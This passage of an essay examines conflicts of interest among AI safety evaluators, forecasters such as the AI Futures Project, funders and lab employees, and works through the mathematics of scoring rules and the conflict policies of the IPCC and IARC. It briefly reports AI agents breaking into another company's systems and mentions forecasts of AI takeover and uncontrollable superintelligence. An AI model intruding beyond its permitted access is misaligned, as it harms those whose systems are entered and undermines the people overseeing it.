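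Staff also have to feel safe talking to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believed it was because of how they had communicated with such evaluators. The company disputed their account and said the dismissals were for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC article that appears in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but even if OpenAI is, employees who have heard about the case may say less to the next evaluator.

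Evaluators are also limited by time, and even a fully independent one could miss most of what matters if it has too little. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators had six days on site. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

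Rival companies have both the expertise and the motive to check each other. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found some concerning behaviour in two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, but judged two of OpenAI's reasoning models to be at least as well aligned as its own. The second finding is easier to believe because it was awkward for Anthropic to report. Rivals' interests aren't opposed in this way on questions about the whole industry, such as whether anyone should be building these systems.

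### Forecasters who want the forecast to change policy

The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. Its stake is in attention, donations and influence rather than in selling a model, and its members would like governments to act on their forecasts. A forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon makes action seem more urgent, so this stake mostly favours early dates. But an early date that passes without incident would damage the reputation the project depends on.

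Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (2025), is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far exceed human abilities. In one ending developers keep racing, and in the other they slow down. Its writers said they were recommending neither, but some of them recommend policies elsewhere. In 2024 Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that companies disclose what their unreleased systems can do, what goals the systems are trained to follow and why the companies consider them safe. They also proposed legal protection for whistleblowers. By 2026 Kokotajlo was going further. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports his view that nobody would be likely to control a superintelligence and that it must not be developed.

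The project published the models behind its dates, which let critics examine the assumptions. One model extrapolated the length of task that AI systems can complete. In one version, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then *n* doublings take

10*T*(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months,

which never exceeds 10*T*, however many doublings are needed.

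In June 2025 a pseudonymous physicist, titotal, argued that this assumption largely determined the result. Suppose *T* is 4.5 months and the target is a task that takes a person a month. Under the formula, AI reaches the target in about 28 months if it starts from 15-minute tasks, and in about 39 months if it starts from one-second tasks, which are 900 times shorter. With a constant doubling time, the figures would be about 42 and 86 months. The starting point, which researchers had measured, therefore matters much less than the 10%, which they had largely assumed.

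Eli Lifland, who had worked on the model, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected errors, but disputed how much they changed the overall picture. In December 2025 the project replaced the model with a new one that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had. A group that cared only about urgency would not have published that. But far more people had read the original story than will ever read the correction, and the story's title was misleading from the start. The writers had treated 2027 as an especially likely year, but several of them thought the main events would more likely than not come later.

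The project has also graded its own predictions for 2025. It found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the story, so events the story placed 24 months ahead would take about 37 months if that pace continued. The project deserves credit for publishing an unflattering grade, but the people who made the predictions also chose which ones to count and how to judge the vague ones. An outsider would be less tempted to be lenient. The grade may also soon be out of date. After METR's report in November 2026, Mowshowitz judged that research at Anthropic was accelerating several months ahead of the story's schedule.

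We can use coding ability to check whether the early steps came on time. But none of this tests the questions that matter most for policy, which are whether loss of control would follow and how much disclosure rules would reduce the chance of it. Even someone who trusts the project's dates has no similar record for judging its policies.

### Funders and employees

Funders can influence research by choosing which questions to pay for, and they seldom need to ask for a particular answer because researchers know what kinds of result are likely to lead to another grant. Williams and colleagues' nuclear survey gives some reassurance. Open Philanthropy, which works to reduce such risks, paid for the survey, but the survey still reported superforecasters' low estimates beside the specialists' higher ones.

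Karger and colleagues, whose 2022 report proposes reciprocal scoring for existential risk, had a stake in the answer too. They disclose that members of Founders Pledge, a group of entrepreneurs who commit part of their wealth to charity, paid for the work. They were also proposing tournaments that would need funding, built around a method that two of them had helped develop. Their closing calculation, which they admit is guesswork, equates a 2.3-percentage-point improvement in the chance of saving a billion lives with 23 million expected lives saved. If each of their four methods helped half as much as they assumed, the gain would fall to about 1 point, or 10 million lives. Readers can check the mathematics of the method themselves, so the disclosure is most useful for the assumptions, which they can't check and might otherwise accept.

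Employees know more than most funders and have more of their income at risk. In 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI, published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at two of these companies, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, a level of risk he considers absurdly high.

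Several of them discussed their own motives. When the conversation turned to marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious because the laboratory pays her. Her disclosure is honest, but the coin-jar experiments suggest that viewers can't work out from it how much to adjust, or even in which direction. Her employer might prefer her to be reassuring, or might benefit if people think its technology is immensely powerful.

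Nanda said that he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. If others think the same way, a survey of current safety staff will overstate how useful people who have worked on safety there think the work is, because those who stopped believing in it have left. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. A funder who wants to know whether a laboratory's safeguards work should therefore also ask former employees, though they may have a motive to justify leaving.

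Palisade acknowledges that its sample isn't representative. It found people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree to take part, and safety teams are overrepresented. AI Impacts carried out a larger survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and received 1,489 answers to a question about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe setback. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18%, but only about a tenth of the people contacted responded. If a fifth of all researchers were alarmed and 20% of them responded, compared with 7.5% of the rest, the overall response rate would be 10%, but alarmed researchers would make up 40% of the answers. This could happen even if nobody had a financial stake or answered insincerely.

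### Whether forecasters should lean towards caution

Some people argue that a scoring rule should deliberately favor overestimates of existential risk by penalizing underestimates more, because underestimating a risk could be catastrophic, while overestimating it wastes money. Karger and colleagues describe this as an ongoing dispute among scholars, and oppose the heavier penalty.

The effect of such a rule is easy to calculate. Suppose the organiser multiplies the penalty by *w* whenever the event happens. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* then expects a quadratic penalty of

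*wq*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*²

for reporting *r*, and she minimises it by reporting

*r* = *wq*/(*wq* + 1 − *q*).

If *w* is 10, someone who believes 0.2% should report about 2%, and someone who believes 1% should report about 9%.

The decision-maker can undo this if she knows *w*. But suppose she has already allowed for the danger of missing a catastrophe by lowering her threshold for action from 10% to 1%. The honest figure of 0.2% is below even the lower threshold, but the skewed figure of 2% is above it, so she acts because she and the forecaster have both applied the same caution. She would also compare risks wrongly if a second panel had used an ordinary rule. Its 1% would look like half the first panel's 2%, when it was really five times the first panel's honest figure of 0.2%.

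This is the practical case for Karger and colleagues' firewall, which leaves caution to the decision-maker. They add that a skewed rule would confuse and frustrate forecasters, and that readers who discovered the skew would trust the field less. Supporters of overstatement could reply that officials do ignore small probabilities, and that a catastrophe may come before a good reputation is of any use. But officials who expect exaggeration will discount every warning, including honest ones, so overstatement will no longer get their attention.

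The logarithmic rule's unlimited penalty for calling a disaster impossible can look like a concession to the cautious side. In fact the rule favours neither side. A forecaster who believes *q* and reports *r* expects a score of

*q* ln *r* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *r*).

This is highest where *q*/*r* equals (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*), which happens only when *r* = *q*. Like the quadratic rule, it rewards her most for reporting her true belief.

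The two rules differ for probabilities near zero. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who had said 1% receives a quadratic penalty of 0.98, while one who had said one in a million receives almost exactly 1. The quadratic rule barely separates them. Under the logarithmic rule their penalties are 4.6 and 13.8. (Karger and colleagues use a version of the quadratic score that runs from 0 to 2, which doubles every penalty but changes nothing else.)

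The table shows how much a forecaster who believes a risk is 0.1% expects to lose by reporting 1% or 0.01% instead, if each point of score is worth $1 million.

| Report | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.81 | $1,403 |
| 0.1% (honest) | $0 | $0 |
| 1% | $81 | $6,738 |

Both rules penalise a tenfold exaggeration more than a tenfold understatement. To outweigh a $50,000 stake in reporting 1%, the organiser would have to pay about $617 million per point under the quadratic rule and $7.4 million under the logarithmic one. Even the smaller sum is far more than most organisers can pay, so the logarithmic rule is mainly useful for making forecasters with no stake take small probabilities seriously.

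It can also unintentionally bring back some caution. A forecaster who dislikes large losses may report a higher probability than she believes, to limit her loss if the disaster happens. An organiser can cap that loss at 13.8 points by setting a minimum answer of one in a million, but then anyone who believes the risk is lower can't report their actual estimate.

### Rules for people with conflicts of interest

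Scientific bodies that advise governments have long dealt with experts who have a stake in the answer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the United Nations, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011. Its authors and officials must declare professional and financial interests that could significantly impair their objectivity or give anyone an unfair advantage. Those with a conflict must resolve it or step aside, though the IPCC can make an exception for an author whose contribution is unique if it can manage the conflict.

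The policy distinguishes a conflict of interest from a strong opinion. An author who firmly believes something but gains nothing personally from it has no conflict, and the IPCC deals with such opinions by balancing its author teams. In the example of the foundation choosing measures against pandemics, the three experts who would run the sewage network have a conflict. The campaigner for research controls may have only an opinion, unless somebody pays him to campaign. The foundation should keep the three experts out of the decision, but it could keep the campaigner and add someone who disagrees with him.

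The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which judges whether substances can cause cancer, divides roles more finely. It can invite a specialist who has important knowledge and a conflict of interest to answer questions at a meeting. The specialist may not chair the meeting, draft the text that interprets the cancer data or take part in the final evaluation. The sewage team could similarly explain its trials to a panel and correct factual mistakes, while people with nothing to gain estimated how much the network would lower the risk.

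Both bodies also keep estimates separate from recommendations. The IPCC describes what different climate policies would probably achieve without telling governments which to adopt, and IARC leaves regulation to others. Some interests remain, because government delegates approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, and some represent countries whose economies depend on oil. But scientists write the full report, and the summary must be consistent with it, so readers can compare the two. Readers of Anthropic's August report could not make that comparison because the fuller version was private.

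The new rules for AI evaluators address some of the same problems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Anthropic's ban on equity removes one obvious stake. But the company under evaluation still selects the evaluators. At the IPCC, governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and an elected bureau of scientists selects among them. A similar body for AI could choose evaluators from a common pool and pay them from a fund that all the companies contribute to.

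Strict exclusion would be harder to copy. The IPCC can replace a conflicted author because thousands of people study the climate. A panel on AI safeguards would lose most of the people who understand them if it excluded everyone who had worked for a laboratory, taken its money or free use of its models, or accepted a grant from a funder with a policy agenda. IARC's division of roles suits such a small field better because people with these ties can supply evidence but cannot write the estimate.
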